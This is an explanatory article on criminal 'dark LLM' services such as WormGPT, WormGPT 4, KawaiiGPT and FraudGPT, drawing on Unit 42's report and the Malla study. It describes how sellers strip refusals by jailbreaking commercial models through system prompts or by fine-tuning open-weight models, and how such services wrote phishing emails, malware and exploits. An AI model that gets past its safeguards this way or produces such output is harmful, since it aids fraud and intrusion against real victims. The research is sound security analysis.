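# The malicious language models named by Unit 42: WormGPT, FraudGPT and KawaiiGPT

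## What Unit 42 reported, and the terms it used

A malicious LLM is a large language model, or a service built on one, that somebody offers for crime with its safety restrictions removed or bypassed. Large language models are the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and the press often calls the criminal ones "dark LLMs". WormGPT was one of the first to become widely known, in July 2023. In November 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, described WormGPT 4, a newer service trading on that name, and a free tool called KawaiiGPT. ITdaily's *Rise of dark LLMs lowers the barrier to cyberattacks* and some other press summaries of the findings added FraudGPT.

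| Tool | How users get it | What it reportedly writes | In the Unit 42 report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | Subscription, advertised on hacking forums; closed the same year | Fraudulent emails, snippets of malicious code | Yes, as history |
| WormGPT 4 (2025) | Subscription, through a website and the messaging app Telegram | Fraudulent emails, a file-encrypting script, a ransom note | Yes, with tests |
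| KawaiiGPT (2025) | Free download from GitHub, a code-sharing site | Fraudulent emails, scripts for spreading through a network and stealing files, a ransom note | Yes, with tests |
| FraudGPT | Sale through Telegram and dark web forums | Fraudulent emails, partial malware, attack scripts | No, press summaries only |

### The report and its press coverage

The report's full title is *The Dual-Use Dilemma of AI: Malicious LLMs*. The Japanese edition, *AIのデュアルユースのジレンマ* (2025), is dated 25 November 2025 and bylined "Unit 42", with no individual authors. That date is consistent with American coverage, as CyberScoop's *Underground AI models promise to be hackers ‘cyber pentesting waifu’* says the report was published on a Tuesday, and 25 November was a Tuesday.

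Unit 42 set out to examine two examples, WormGPT and KawaiiGPT. The English text gives a short history of the 2023 WormGPT, then reports hands-on tests of WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT. It does not mention FraudGPT, and neither does the early coverage in CyberScoop or in SecurityWeek's *WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT*.

The mention of FraudGPT comes from ITdaily's summary, which was online by 17 January 2026, and from VOI's *Palo Alto Networks Reveals the Dangers of Dark LLMs*, an undated Indonesian article. VOI also credits Unit 42 with three findings about cybercrime in Indonesia, although the English report does not mention the country, and quotes an unnamed speaker. Both outlets may have worked from regional press material supplied by Palo Alto Networks, but this is a guess. Searches in five languages found no company statement from January 2026 that explains the extra name. Unit 42's published tests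 provide no evidence about FraudGPT, and ITdaily describes its abilities only together with those of the other tools.

### How a language model comes to stop refusing

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training. The program predicts the next fragment of a text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct fragment more likely. After training on enough prose and program code, the model can draft a letter or a script on request. It can draft a fraudulent letter just as well, because it learns to predict honest and fraudulent text in the same way.

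Developers of mainstream assistants therefore train their models further to decline harmful requests, a behavior the field calls refusal. TechRadar's *Malicious LLMs are letting even unskilled hackers to craft dangerous new malware* includes bomb-making and cybercrime among its examples of such requests. AI companies often run separate filters as well, but refusal is only a tendency, stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned. Someone who controls the input can try to word a request so that the model complies, and someone who has the parameters can remove the tendency with further training.

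A seller can therefore offer an unrestricted service in three ways: by jailbreaking a commercial model, altering an open-weight model, or training a model on criminal material. These roughly match the jailbroken, open-source and bespoke tools that Digital Watch's *Underground AI tools marketed for hacking raise alarms among cybersecurity experts* lists as on offer.

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse, without changing the model itself. The seller can open an account with an AI company and put the jailbreak into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's messages. The customer then buys a wrapper, a thin program or website that passes requests to someone else's model and presents the answers as its own. The backend model is the model that produces the answers, whatever the service is called. The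 AI company keeps control of it and can close the seller's account or train the next version to resist the jailbreak.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The seller can fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on chosen examples, to make it refuse less often. The result is an uncensored model, one that seldom refuses. No company can withdraw a copy that is already in circulation, but somebody has to pay for the computers that run it.

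Training on criminal material usually starts from a downloaded model too, since building one from scratch costs far more. The difference is that the model is then trained on examples such as malware, phishing templates and write-ups of software flaws. These are meant to add new capabilities, whereas removing refusals only exposes those the model already has. The creator of the 2023 WormGPT claimed to have trained it this way. Customers can't easily check such a claim, because the chat window looks the same whichever model is behind it.

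Unit 42 defines malicious LLMs more narrowly than the press does. Its definition covers models whose makers removed the safety constraints "during their foundational training or fine-tuning process", so it excludes wrappers around jailbroken commercial models. Unit 42 could not establish that either of the tools it tested meets this definition. WormGPT 4's developers neither confirm nor deny that they rely on jailbreaking. Unit 42 qualifies the claim that KawaiiGPT is custom-built only with the words "whether true or not", and CyberScoop thought the tool was likely a copy of an open-source or older commercial model. Unit 42 nevertheless introduces both as "purpose-built models". The distinction affects how these services could be shut down, because an AI company can cut off a wrapper's access to its model, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

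### The stages of an intrusion

Most of the remaining vocabulary names stages of an attack. An intruder usually begins with reconnaissance, which means finding out who works at the target, which systems it runs and where they are exposed. The next stage is getting in, often by phishing, which is sending messages that impersonate a trusted sender to obtain credentials, money or access. Spear phishing is tailored to a particular person, and vishing is phishing by telephone. In business email compromise, the attacker poses as an executive or supplier to induce a payment or a disclosure. This fraud can be carried out without malicious software (malware).

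If the intruder wants more than one payment, they next run commands or malware on a machine inside the victim's network. Polymorphic malware changes its form from copy to copy so that detectors looking for a known pattern miss it. From the first machine, the intruder tries to gain higher permissions (privilege escalation) and reach other computers on the same network (lateral movement). Exfiltration is copying data out of the victim's systems. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, and a ransom note sets out the terms.

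Criminals already bought and rented help with all of this before language models arrived. This trade, called cybercrime-as-a-service, supplies criminal tools and labour to people who could not build the tools themselves. Unit 42 places WormGPT 4 in that market.

Unit 42 shows test results for only some of these stages: phishing, lateral movement, exfiltration and ransomware. Its report describes polymorphic malware and automated reconnaissance as features that sellers advertise, but includes no test of either. SecurityWeek then listed both advertised features among the things that dark LLMs enable attackers to do.

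### The dual-use argument

Unit 42 describes language models as "dual-use", a term it borrows from debates about nuclear physics and biotechnology. The models write fluent text that suits its context, and they write, correct and modify working code. Defenders can use both abilities to respond faster, but attackers can use the first for phishing and the second for malware. Unit 42 concludes that often only the developer's intent and the absence of guardrails separate a research tool from an engine for producing threats.

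Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the models were comparable to two security-testing tools that criminals also use. Metasploit is a framework for trying out attacks. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for simulating intrusions, which criminals began using after they cracked it.

This seems the better comparison, and it makes the report's conclusion less alarming. Attackers had ready-made tools long before chatbots, so the dual-use premise alone doesn't show how much a malicious LLM adds. Unit 42 concedes that the lateral movement script it obtained from KawaiiGPT offers nothing hugely novel. Orange Business (2025), which also sells security services, accepts the premise, reasoning that a productivity tool will make attackers more productive too. But its research suggests that existing security practices are often sufficient against many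 of the threats if organisations apply them consistently.

Treating guardrails as the dividing line is also a problem, because a lack of refusals makes a tool convenient for criminals without making it capable. Shortly before the report came out, Claude's developer, Anthropic, disclosed that Chinese spies had abused the model in a hacking campaign. According to SecurityWeek, the AI reportedly did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Claude is a mainstream model with refusals, yet CyberScoop judged the abilities described in Unit 42's report to be weaker than those in that campaign.

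Unit 42 calls for mandatory safety training and adversarial testing before developers release foundation models, government standards to address the spread of malicious models, and international efforts against the services sellers use to make money. The demand on developers is weakened by the fact that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. Pressure on sellers' income would apply regardless of how the backend model came to stop refusing, but it would do nothing about a free tool.

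### "Scale over skill" and "time compression"

Palo Alto Networks sells defences against the attacks its researchers describe. The report advertises the company's AI Security Assessment near the top and again at the end, beside the phone numbers of its incident response team. This commercial interest is a reason to discount the report's more dramatic sentences, but a weaker reason to doubt its observations, such as that a particular tool produced a particular script. The company also has evidence that outsiders lack, because its products send back records, called telemetry, from customers' machines and networks.

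Unit 42 makes two main claims. The first, which it calls "scale over skill", is that malicious LLMs let low-skilled attackers run high-volume campaigns of better quality than past attacks. The second, "time compression", is that work which took hours or days (researching a target, writing a personalised lure, producing basic code) now takes minutes of prompting.

A good test of scale over skill would give novices the same tasks with a malicious LLM, with a mainstream assistant and with neither, and count how many succeed. Short of that, investigators could trace working attacks to unskilled people using these tools. Unit 42 offers neither kind of evidence. Its own researchers, who are experts, typed in requests and inspected the results. This shows that the tools comply and that some of the code works, but not that a beginner could get into a network, deploy the code there and understand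 why it failed. The report also counts hundreds of Telegram subscribers and self-reported users, which is evidence of interest. Unit 42 writes that its analysis "confirms that attackers are actively using malicious LLMs", but the report describes no intrusion in which anybody used one.

Piazza gave CyberScoop a plausible explanation of how the tools could help a novice. A user who doesn't know the term "lateral movement" can ask how to find other systems on the network, and the tool may supply a script. But Piazza also acknowledged that most of the malware code that language models generated in Palo Alto Networks' internal tests was easy to detect, which limits how much it helps a novice.

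Later telemetry also suggests that AI gives attackers scale more than skill. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 malware samples that involve AI in some capacity. Only 12 of them, about 3 percent, reached machines in real use, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*. Kovacs took this to mean that AI speeds up the writing of malware without making it succeed more often. The support is loose, because the samples include malware that merely impersonates an AI brand, and the 3 percent is hard to interpret without the equivalent rate for malware that doesn't involve AI. Still, the data include a count of samples that reached victims, which the 2025 report lacks.

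Measuring time compression would require timing the same people as they prepare the same attack with and without the tool. Unit 42 says that the tools answered instantly, but it timed no complete preparation and gives no baseline. Incident records come somewhat closer to such a measurement. TechRadar's *AI is helping hackers make new malware faster and more complex* cites a figure from Unit 42's annual incident response report of 72 minutes for attackers to exfiltrate data, compared with around five hours in "the pre-AI era". That is roughly a fourfold gain, much smaller than a reduction from days to minutes. It also covers the theft itself, not the research and writing that the claim is about, and attackers may have become faster for reasons unrelated to AI.

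More recent cases involve AI agents, programs in which a model issues commands and acts on the results instead of handing text to a person. Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, describe an attacker who used autonomous agents to breach a company's network within hours. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which agents automated intrusions across several platforms with standard tools. Sherrod DeGrippo, Unit 42's vice president for threat intelligence, now makes the low-skill claim about frontier AI, the most capable models from the leading laboratories. Cybersecurity Dive reports DeGrippo as saying that a lone attacker with such a model could operate at the level of a nation-state without extensive training. Evidence from these cases may well support both claims for frontier models and agents,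 but it would not automatically apply to a chatbot sold on Telegram.

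## WormGPT and FraudGPT in 2023

WormGPT was on sale for about six weeks. According to TrendAI's *Hype vs. Reality*, a user called "Last" announced the project in March 2023 on Hack Forums, a large English-language forum with a busy market in criminal tools. Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* says sales began on 28 June. The press noticed WormGPT on 13 July, when the email security company SlashNext published a test of it, which is presumably why Unit 42 says it emerged in July.

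FraudGPT followed on 22 July, from a different seller. The two names have appeared together ever since, but the evidence for WormGPT is much stronger. SlashNext got WormGPT to write an email, while no researcher has reported getting FraudGPT to write anything.

### The model behind WormGPT

In an exchange that SOCRadar describes as candid, a prospective buyer asked Last which model the service used. Last answered that it was GPT-J, trained further on data from several sources with a focus on malware. GPT-J 6B is an open-weight model from 2021 with about six billion parameters, and it was already rather dated by the summer of 2023. Some early coverage confused the two models. SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom ‘WormGPT’ for business email compromise attacks* (2023), for example, dates WormGPT's development to 2021.

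Last kept WormGPT's training data secret, and TrendAI's researchers didn't know what went into any fine-tuning. They still thought WormGPT was most likely the only real custom model mentioned on Hack Forums, and they held to that view in TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* (2024). By then, most rival services had turned out to be jailbreaks or apparent scams.

The claim about GPT-J is fairly believable, if only because a seller inventing a backend model would probably have picked a more impressive one. There was also a real service of some kind. On 21 July a careless customer published the address of the interface connecting the tool to its model, and Outpost24 found that it required no login, so anyone with the address could use WormGPT for free. But a wrapper could also have used such an interface. Last also advertised "multiple AI models" and a version 2 that let the user switch between them,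 which is hard to reconcile with a single fine-tuned GPT-J.

The claim that WormGPT was fine-tuned on secret malware data is less certain, and the data may have added little. In a farewell message that Outpost24 preserved, Last wrote that WormGPT was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get similar results with the same GPT-J model.

Outside evidence of what WormGPT could do in practice comes from a single test. Daniel Kelley, a former criminal hacker working with SlashNext, asked it for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice. In the report, syndicated as Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), Kelley called the result "remarkably persuasive" and "strategically cunning". Kelley didn't give another model the same request or show the email to anyone who might have fallen for it, and SlashNext sells protection against this kind of fraud. The report describes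 no test of malware, and the only evidence that WormGPT could produce it is the screenshots in Last's adverts, which show it writing malicious Python scripts.

LevelBlue's *WormGPT and FraudGPT* informally compares WormGPT with ChatGPT, though without access to WormGPT itself. The test took the requirements from WormGPT's advertised Python example and from SlashNext's email and gave them to ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote the script when the request looked legitimate. It refused to write the phishing email at first, but produced a politer version after the request was reworded. LevelBlue found little difference between the two tools on these samples. A criminal who could word a request carefully would thus have gained mostly convenience from WormGPT, at least for short emails and simple scripts.

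### "Uncensored, not blackhat"

On 8 August Krebs on Security (2023), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, identified Last as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. Krebs had traced an old forum nickname to social media accounts, and Morais agreed to talk. Morais said he had done only 30 to 35 percent of the work on WormGPT and other coders had done the rest. About 200 customers had paid by then. Morais confirmed that WormGPT had used GPT-J 6B since launch and said that, apart from its large dataset, it was no different from any other uncensored AI or from ChatGPT with jailbreaks.

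Last first sold licences only on Hack Forums, but by August was also selling them through a Telegram channel. Outpost24 found a second advert, posted on 14 July on the Russian-language crime forum Exploit, and a second set of sellers' accounts under the name Darkstux. Darkstux was probably the developer and Last the salesman. On 15 July Last wrote that the developer was thinking of buying the whole project, and a rival Telegram channel appeared the next day. Last then dismissed all other outlets as resellers or scammers, and customers had no good way of knowing whom to pay.

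At the end of July the Telegram channel complained about the press coverage and announced, "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" ("Blackhat" refers to criminal hacking.) Morais repeated the defence to Krebs, citing legitimate uses such as repairing website code and configuring firewalls. The defence is hard to take at face value, because Last's launch advert had offered an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff", and the same account had been used to sell a data-stealing program in 2022. In late July Last was still telling forum users that WormGPT would write malware that most antivirus products would miss.

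However, Morais does seem to have started restricting the service, which had been sold for its lack of refusals. Within a month of SlashNext's test, he said the team had blocked requests about murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child sexual abuse material, ransomware and financial crime. He said they were also working on blocking business email compromise, the task that had made WormGPT famous. It was still possible, but the answers usually came out incomplete.

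Krebs found WormGPT still on sale, so Unit 42's date of "mid-2023" for the closure is a little early. TrendAI and SOCRadar put the end of sales on 8 August, the day the interview appeared. Outpost24 gives 9 August, perhaps because of time zones. Last blamed the bad publicity, and Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* repeats this reason but qualifies it with "ostensibly". Outpost24 points to the timing instead. Hostile coverage had run for almost four weeks without stopping sales, but the project closed within about a day of Krebs publishing its frontman's name, so the loss of anonymity seems the more likely reason.

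Some customers had bought yearly or lifetime licences and were left with nothing. By 9 August, a seller on another forum was offering a $10 substitute called Evil-GPT. In 2024 criminal shops were again selling several versions of WormGPT, according to Insurance Business' *Cybercriminal abuse of generative AI on the rise*. A tool called WormGPT 4 followed in 2025.

The best-known figure for WormGPT's earnings comes from *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which traced 84 payments, worth $28,325 in total, to two cryptocurrency addresses associated with the tool. The payments run from 20 July to 12 September, so they miss the first three weeks of sales and continue for a month after the service shut. The researchers paid for access and never received it, and other buyers complained of the same thing on forums, so some of the revenue may have come from people who received nothing.

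### Whether FraudGPT existed

Rakesh Krishnan of the security company Netenrich published the first report on FraudGPT on 25 July 2023. Netenrich's *FraudGPT* traces the tool to a seller, CanadianKingpin12, who advertised on Telegram and on dark web markets and forums. The seller had opened the Telegram channel a month earlier and claimed to be a verified vendor on half a dozen dark web markets. Krishnan guessed that the seller moved to Telegram to avoid "exit scams", in which a market's operators disappear with everyone's money. Abnormal AI's *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* instead attributes the move to the big forums, which kept removing the FraudGPT threads for breaking their rules.

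The adverts promised malicious code, undetectable malware, phishing pages, scam letters, hacking tools and lessons in hacking. FraudGPT was also advertised as a way to find leaks, software vulnerabilities and targets for carding (fraud with stolen bank cards), including cards that lacked an extra security check and shops where stolen cards worked. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* reproduces a longer list from a later FraudGPT site, which adds a card checker, web hosting for phishing pages and a vulnerability scanner for "PRO" customers. Much of this is ordinary criminal software that no language model could supply by itself.

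The adverts for FraudGPT also listed more than 3,000 confirmed sales and reviews when the product was only days old. Outpost24 found that the number probably referred to the seller's whole career rather than to FraudGPT. CanadianKingpin12 had been selling illegal services under a similar name since at least 2019, and claimed over 3,000 confirmed sales in that time.

Kelley posed as a buyer, and the seller said FraudGPT was significantly better than WormGPT, according to Security Boulevard's *After WormGPT and FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBART are on the Horizon* (2023). Kelley thought one person might be behind both tools, since the seller seemed able to supply either. Outpost24 looked for a direct connection between the two sellers and didn't find one. Lin and colleagues paid for FraudGPT through a site that promised to email access automatically, but they received nothing.

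Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, got furthest in trying to access FraudGPT. After long negotiation on Telegram, its researchers received a username and password for the FraudGPT site, but the login failed. CanadianKingpin12 then asked for cryptocurrency to buy a "crack" for the login page. Talos concluded that there was no working product, and heard from victims who had lost money in the same way.

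That attempt came well after the summer of 2023, so it can't rule out that something worked at the start. TrendAI thought FraudGPT was probably a wrapper that passed jailbroken requests to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts. Within days the seller was also offering DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT, and TrendAI argued that nobody could have paid for and trained four models when even WormGPT had taken a team several months. CanadianKingpin12 claimed only to be reselling other people's tools, but TrendAI found no proof that any of the four worked, only promotional material and demonstration videos. The seller began deleting the adverts and videos on 3 August, and by 2024 TrendAI was listing FraudGPT as possibly a scam. On this evidence, FraudGPT was either a short-lived wrapper or never a working product, and it doesn't support claims about what malicious LLMs can do.

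### What the two tools cost

Prices varied by outlet and, for WormGPT, by which of the two sellers a customer used. Netenrich found FraudGPT for sale at $200 a month and $1,700 a year, and The Hacker News' *New AI Tool 'FraudGPT' Emerges, Tailored for Sophisticated Attacks* (2023) also lists a six-month price of $1,000. Other researchers found it for less than half as much.

| Reported by | WormGPT | FraudGPT |
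|---|---|---|
| Krebs on Security | €500 to €5,000 per licence | not covered |
| TrendAI | €100 a month, €550 a year, €5,000 for a private setup | $90 a month |
| LevelBlue | €60–100 a month, €550 a year, €5,000 for a private build | $90–200 a month, $800–1,700 a year |
| Outpost24 | From Last: €100 a month, €550 a year, €5,000 for a private setup. From Darkstux: $90 a month, $850 a year | $90 a month, $700 a year |
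| Netenrich | not covered | $200 a month, $1,700 a year |
| Lin and colleagues | €109 a month | €90 a month |

LevelBlue's researcher could not tell whether FraudGPT's prices varied because of market fees, greed or someone imitating the seller. If the advertised product did not exist, the prices were only what the seller thought people would pay.

### How the *Malla* study counted 212 services

Lin and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington did the first systematic study of this market. They call a malicious LLM application a "Malla". They posted the study in January 2024 and presented it at USENIX Security that year. It describes the models of 2023, which are far weaker than current ones, but it remains useful because the team bought and tested the services instead of relying on their adverts.

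The headline count of 212 combines two very different categories, and only 14 of the entries were commercial services. To find these services, the team collected 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between 30 November 2022 and 12 October 2023. They searched the listings with 145 keywords, filtered the results with GPT-4, and checked the remainder by hand. This left 25 relevant listings from 11 vendors.

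The other 198 were free chatbots that members of the public had set up on Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate platforms where users write a system prompt and attach it to an existing model. A keyword search there turned up 749 candidates, and an automatic classifier flagged 571 of them as suspicious. The team sent each of these a set of malicious requests three times and counted the chatbot if it gave even one usable answer. This is a low threshold, so the total of 212 isn't a count of criminal businesses. The chatbots on FlowGPT still attracted users, with an average usage count of about 10,600, against roughly 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary ones.

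The researchers obtained nine of the 14 commercial services, seven by paying and two as free samples. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious and refused to deal with them. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and a service called BLACKHATGPT took their money and sent nothing, so the study did not test the output of WormGPT or FraudGPT. The study has a listing, a price and a failed purchase for each of the two, plus the payment records for WormGPT.

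In an appendix, Lin and colleagues measured how closely each service's code resembled code from GPT-3.5 under publicly known jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For WormGPT, they had only the examples in its adverts. On average, every other service's code was closer to the jailbroken GPT-3.5 code than to its rivals' code, but WormGPT's was slightly closer to its rivals' (0.170) than to GPT-3.5's (0.162). This fits the claim that WormGPT ran on a different model, but the difference is tiny and adverts are a poor sample.

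### The eight backend models

The team found the names of some backend models in the services' source code or on their Poe and FlowGPT pages. For services that ran on websites, the researchers identified the model by watching the traffic between their browser and the server.

It was still unclear which models DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT used, so the team built a classifier to identify a model from its writing. They sent the same malicious requests to six candidate models and collected 15,114 answers to train and test the classifier. It scored 0.87 for both precision and recall on answers held back from training. It could only choose among those six models, but its results agreed with the traffic data and the sellers' claims. GPT-J was one of the six, and the classifier did not pick it for any of the three services.

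The eight models, none of them built by criminals, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and two open-weight models, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. In the conference slides, Lin (2024) lists an OpenAI model behind eight of the nine services tested. GPT-3.5 also powered 174 of the 198 free chatbots.

Lin and colleagues call the two Davinci models "uncensored", although they were older commercial products that OpenAI ran on its own computers. Both complied without any jailbreak. When OpenAI retired both on 4 January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. Only four of the nine services were still running by March.

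### What the nine services could produce

The researchers took 31 malicious requests from screenshots in the sellers' adverts (21 for code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites) and put each to every service three times. They checked first that an answer contained code, an email or a web page. Code then had to compile, web pages had to work in a browser, and emails had to be readable by a general audience according to a standard formula. Finally, code and web pages had to escape detection by VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products at once, and emails had to get past a spam filter called OOPSpam. The table gives the share of answers that passed every check.

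| Service | Price | Backend model | Code | Emails | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 63% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 52% | 27% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 0% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 13% | 0% |
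| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 19% | 0% | 13% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | GPT-3.5 | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | 27% |

More expensive services did not produce better output. A month of BadGPT cost twelve times as much as a one-time purchase of Evil-GPT, but BadGPT did worse at code and emails and no better at websites. The differences come largely from the backend model and how well the seller had bypassed its refusals. The three services on Davinci models returned code for between 89 and 100 percent of the code requests, because those models seldom refused. XXXGPT, which used a jailbreak on GPT-3.5, returned code for only 14 percent. EscapeGPT also ran on GPT-3.5, but it returned code for 78 percent, presumably because its jailbreak was better, and most of that code compiled.

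FreedomGPT failed for a different reason. Its open-weight model returned code nine times out of ten, but only about a fifth of its answers compiled. In 2023 the open-weight models in the study were clearly behind OpenAI's.

WolfGPT's emails did well in the test partly because they were short. They averaged 67 words, against 196 for the other services, so they contained fewer of the words the spam filter looks for. The free chatbots did poorly overall. Their average pass rate was 25 to 29 percent for code and about 5 percent for emails, and they refused around half of the website requests on ethical grounds.

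According to the paper, these checks measure quality, not whether an attack would work. Freshly written code can escape VirusTotal easily, since many antivirus products look for patterns they have seen before. Two security professionals reviewed 60 of the samples that had passed and found that seven were harmless. The rest had some malicious function, such as deleting files or stealing browser cookies.

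### Exploits and phishing in practice

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a specific flaw in a program, and sellers advertised that their services could write exploits. Lin and colleagues installed a version of VICIdial, a call-centre program, with two known flaws, and asked the nine services for exploits. They received 50, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Only five contained an attack of the right general type, and most of the others printed a description of the flaw or fetched the web page about it.

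The team then tried 39 compilable exploits, including some written for a third flaw, on WebGoat, a deliberately vulnerable program used for teaching. Seven succeeded, all from XXXGPT and BadGPT, which had ranked near the bottom for code. The services could write a textbook attack that worked on a teaching program, but could not adapt one to real software. Someone who needed the tool because they couldn't write an exploit would have been unable to fix the ones that failed.

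The malicious services also did poorly at phishing. The researchers showed 83 American adults a mixture of genuine emails, phishing emails from before GPT-3.5, and phishing emails written by the services. Participants identified 78 percent of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69 percent of the older ones. For websites, the figures were 73 and 58 percent. However, participants were suspicious in general, mistaking nearly four in ten genuine emails for phishing, and they saw no sender addresses or links, which people normally use to judge a message.

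About three quarters of the machine-written emails urgently demanded account details or money, whereas most of the older ones tried to start a conversation or get the reader to open a document. The prompts came from the sellers' adverts, so a more patient criminal might have got subtler emails from the services. This is the only test of 2023's malicious LLMs described here that involved actual readers. It gives little support to SlashNext's impression of a "remarkably persuasive" tool, although it did not include WormGPT.

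Lin and colleagues also looked for traces of the services in real attacks. Nobody had previously submitted the services' code samples to VirusTotal, and none of the 71 phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages the researchers collected closely matched the services' output. But a model seldom produces the same output twice, so this search would have missed most real use.

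## WormGPT 4, sold by subscription

WormGPT 4 has no known connection with the first WormGPT apart from the name. Its website calls the product WormGPT, and only the Telegram channel adds the number. Unit 42 adopted the number to distinguish this service from other sites using the brand. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market survey by an American security company, lists "WormGPT v4" among the opportunistic copycats and says that the modern variants share no code with the original.

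Unit 42 dates the start of the sales campaigns to around 27 September 2025, about two years after the first WormGPT closed and two months before its report. The sellers advertised on Telegram and on underground forums such as DarknetArmy, and sold access through both the website and the Telegram channel. On the website, they offered a free trial and promised "an AI without boundaries". Unit 42 does not name the developers.

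### Four plans and a source-code offer

The website listed four plans. Press reports usually leave out the three-month one, which appears only in Unit 42's screenshot of the price list.

| Plan | Price | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $50 | $50.00 |
| Three months | $110 | $36.67 |
| One year | $175 | $14.58 |
| Lifetime | $220 | $18.33 over one year, $9.17 over two |

The lifetime plan costs $220, the same as two three-month plans, so it saves money over them from the seventh month. A customer paying monthly would exceed the lifetime price with the fifth payment, which brings the total to $250. The annual plan costs $45 less than the lifetime plan, but renewing it once would bring the total to $350.

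Lifetime access is therefore the best deal for anyone who expects to use the tool for more than a year, if it lasts that long. It may not, since the first WormGPT sold yearly subscriptions but closed after about six weeks of sales. A seller who expected to be in business for years would also have little reason to give up all future renewals for an extra $45. The seller seems to want the money now, although ordinary software companies also use lifetime deals to attract early customers.

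WormGPT 4 was cheap by the standards of 2023, when the first WormGPT cost €550 a year and some adverts listed FraudGPT at $1,700. Rapid7 cautions that prices in this market are only indicative, because takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep changing them.

The advertised features include unlimited generations, which is odd for a single payment. Every answer uses computing time, so a heavy user on the lifetime plan would eventually cost the seller more than $220. The seller could avoid that cost by using stolen access. Rapid7 describes a trade in stolen AI accounts and hijacked API keys (the codes that let a program use a company's model), which criminals use to run up charges on a victim's bill. There is no evidence that WormGPT 4 does this. A model that is cheap to run, or a plan to run the service only briefly, would also explain the offer.

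SecurityWeek says that the $220 plan includes WormGPT 4's source code, while CyberScoop describes the code as something customers can buy. In its text, Unit 42 mentions only an option to acquire "the full source code".

It is also unclear what a buyer of the source code would get, because the code for a website or chatbot is separate from the parameters of the model behind it. If WormGPT 4 is a wrapper around an AI company's model, the code might amount to a chat interface and a jailbreak, and it would stop being useful once the company blocked the jailbreak. If the service uses an open-weight model, the buyer would still need the parameters and a computer able to run them. Inspecting the code might have revealed the backend model, but Unit 42 doesn't report having done so.

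### What 571 subscribers could mean

The Telegram channel had 571 subscribers when Unit 42 took its screenshot. A Telegram subscriber is someone who follows a channel, usually for free, so the 571 could include security researchers, journalists, rival sellers and curious people who never bought anything. Unit 42 nevertheless treats the number as evidence of a "dedicated and active user base". Techzine's *Malicious LLMs lower the threshold for cybercrime* adds to the confusion by saying that "the platform" has over 500 subscribers, directly after listing the subscription prices.

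The number of people in the channel isn't enough to estimate revenue. If all 571 had bought one month, the seller would have made $28,550, and if all had bought lifetime access, $125,620. If only one in twenty had paid, about 29 customers would have brought in $1,450 for one month each or $6,380 for lifetime access. Revenue could also exceed $125,620, because someone could pay through the website without joining the channel. A better estimate would require payment records like those Lin and colleagues found for the first WormGPT.

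Customer records from a public website using the WormGPT name may have leaked. On 10 February 2026 a user of BreachForums, a forum where criminals trade stolen data, posted what they said was the site's full customer database. According to SOCRadar's *Alleged Discord Exploit Sale & WormGPT Database Leak Detected*, the poster claimed it covered more than 19,000 users and included email addresses, payment data and subscription details. Zimmermann, relaying a report by the news site Cybernews in *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say*, writes that the operators had not confirmed the leak but that the sample looked consistent with real user records. The sample reportedly showed each user's plan, currency and amount paid.

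Rankiteo's *WormGPT* (2026), another summary of the Cybernews report, gives the service's prices as $50 a month or $220 for life. WormGPT 4 has the same prices, so the leaked database may belong to the service Unit 42 tested. But another seller could have copied the prices, and SOCRadar, which looked at the website and the leak, doesn't connect either to Unit 42's report.

WormGPT 4's website offered a free trial, so even if the service is the same, many of the 19,000 users may never have paid. Adding up the amounts in the database would give a much better revenue figure than multiplying Telegram subscribers by a price, but none of these reports on the leak gives a total.

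### What Unit 42 generated, ran and asserted

Unit 42 shows two pieces of output from WormGPT 4: a file-encrypting script with an optional exfiltration component, and a ransom note. Unit 42 makes its strongest claims about phishing but shows no phishing output from this tool.

| Task | What Unit 42 shows | Does it report running or trying the output? | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting files | A script in the chat window | No | The script is functional |
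| Exfiltration | An optional part of the same script | No | The tool is aimed at semi-professional, profit-driven crime |
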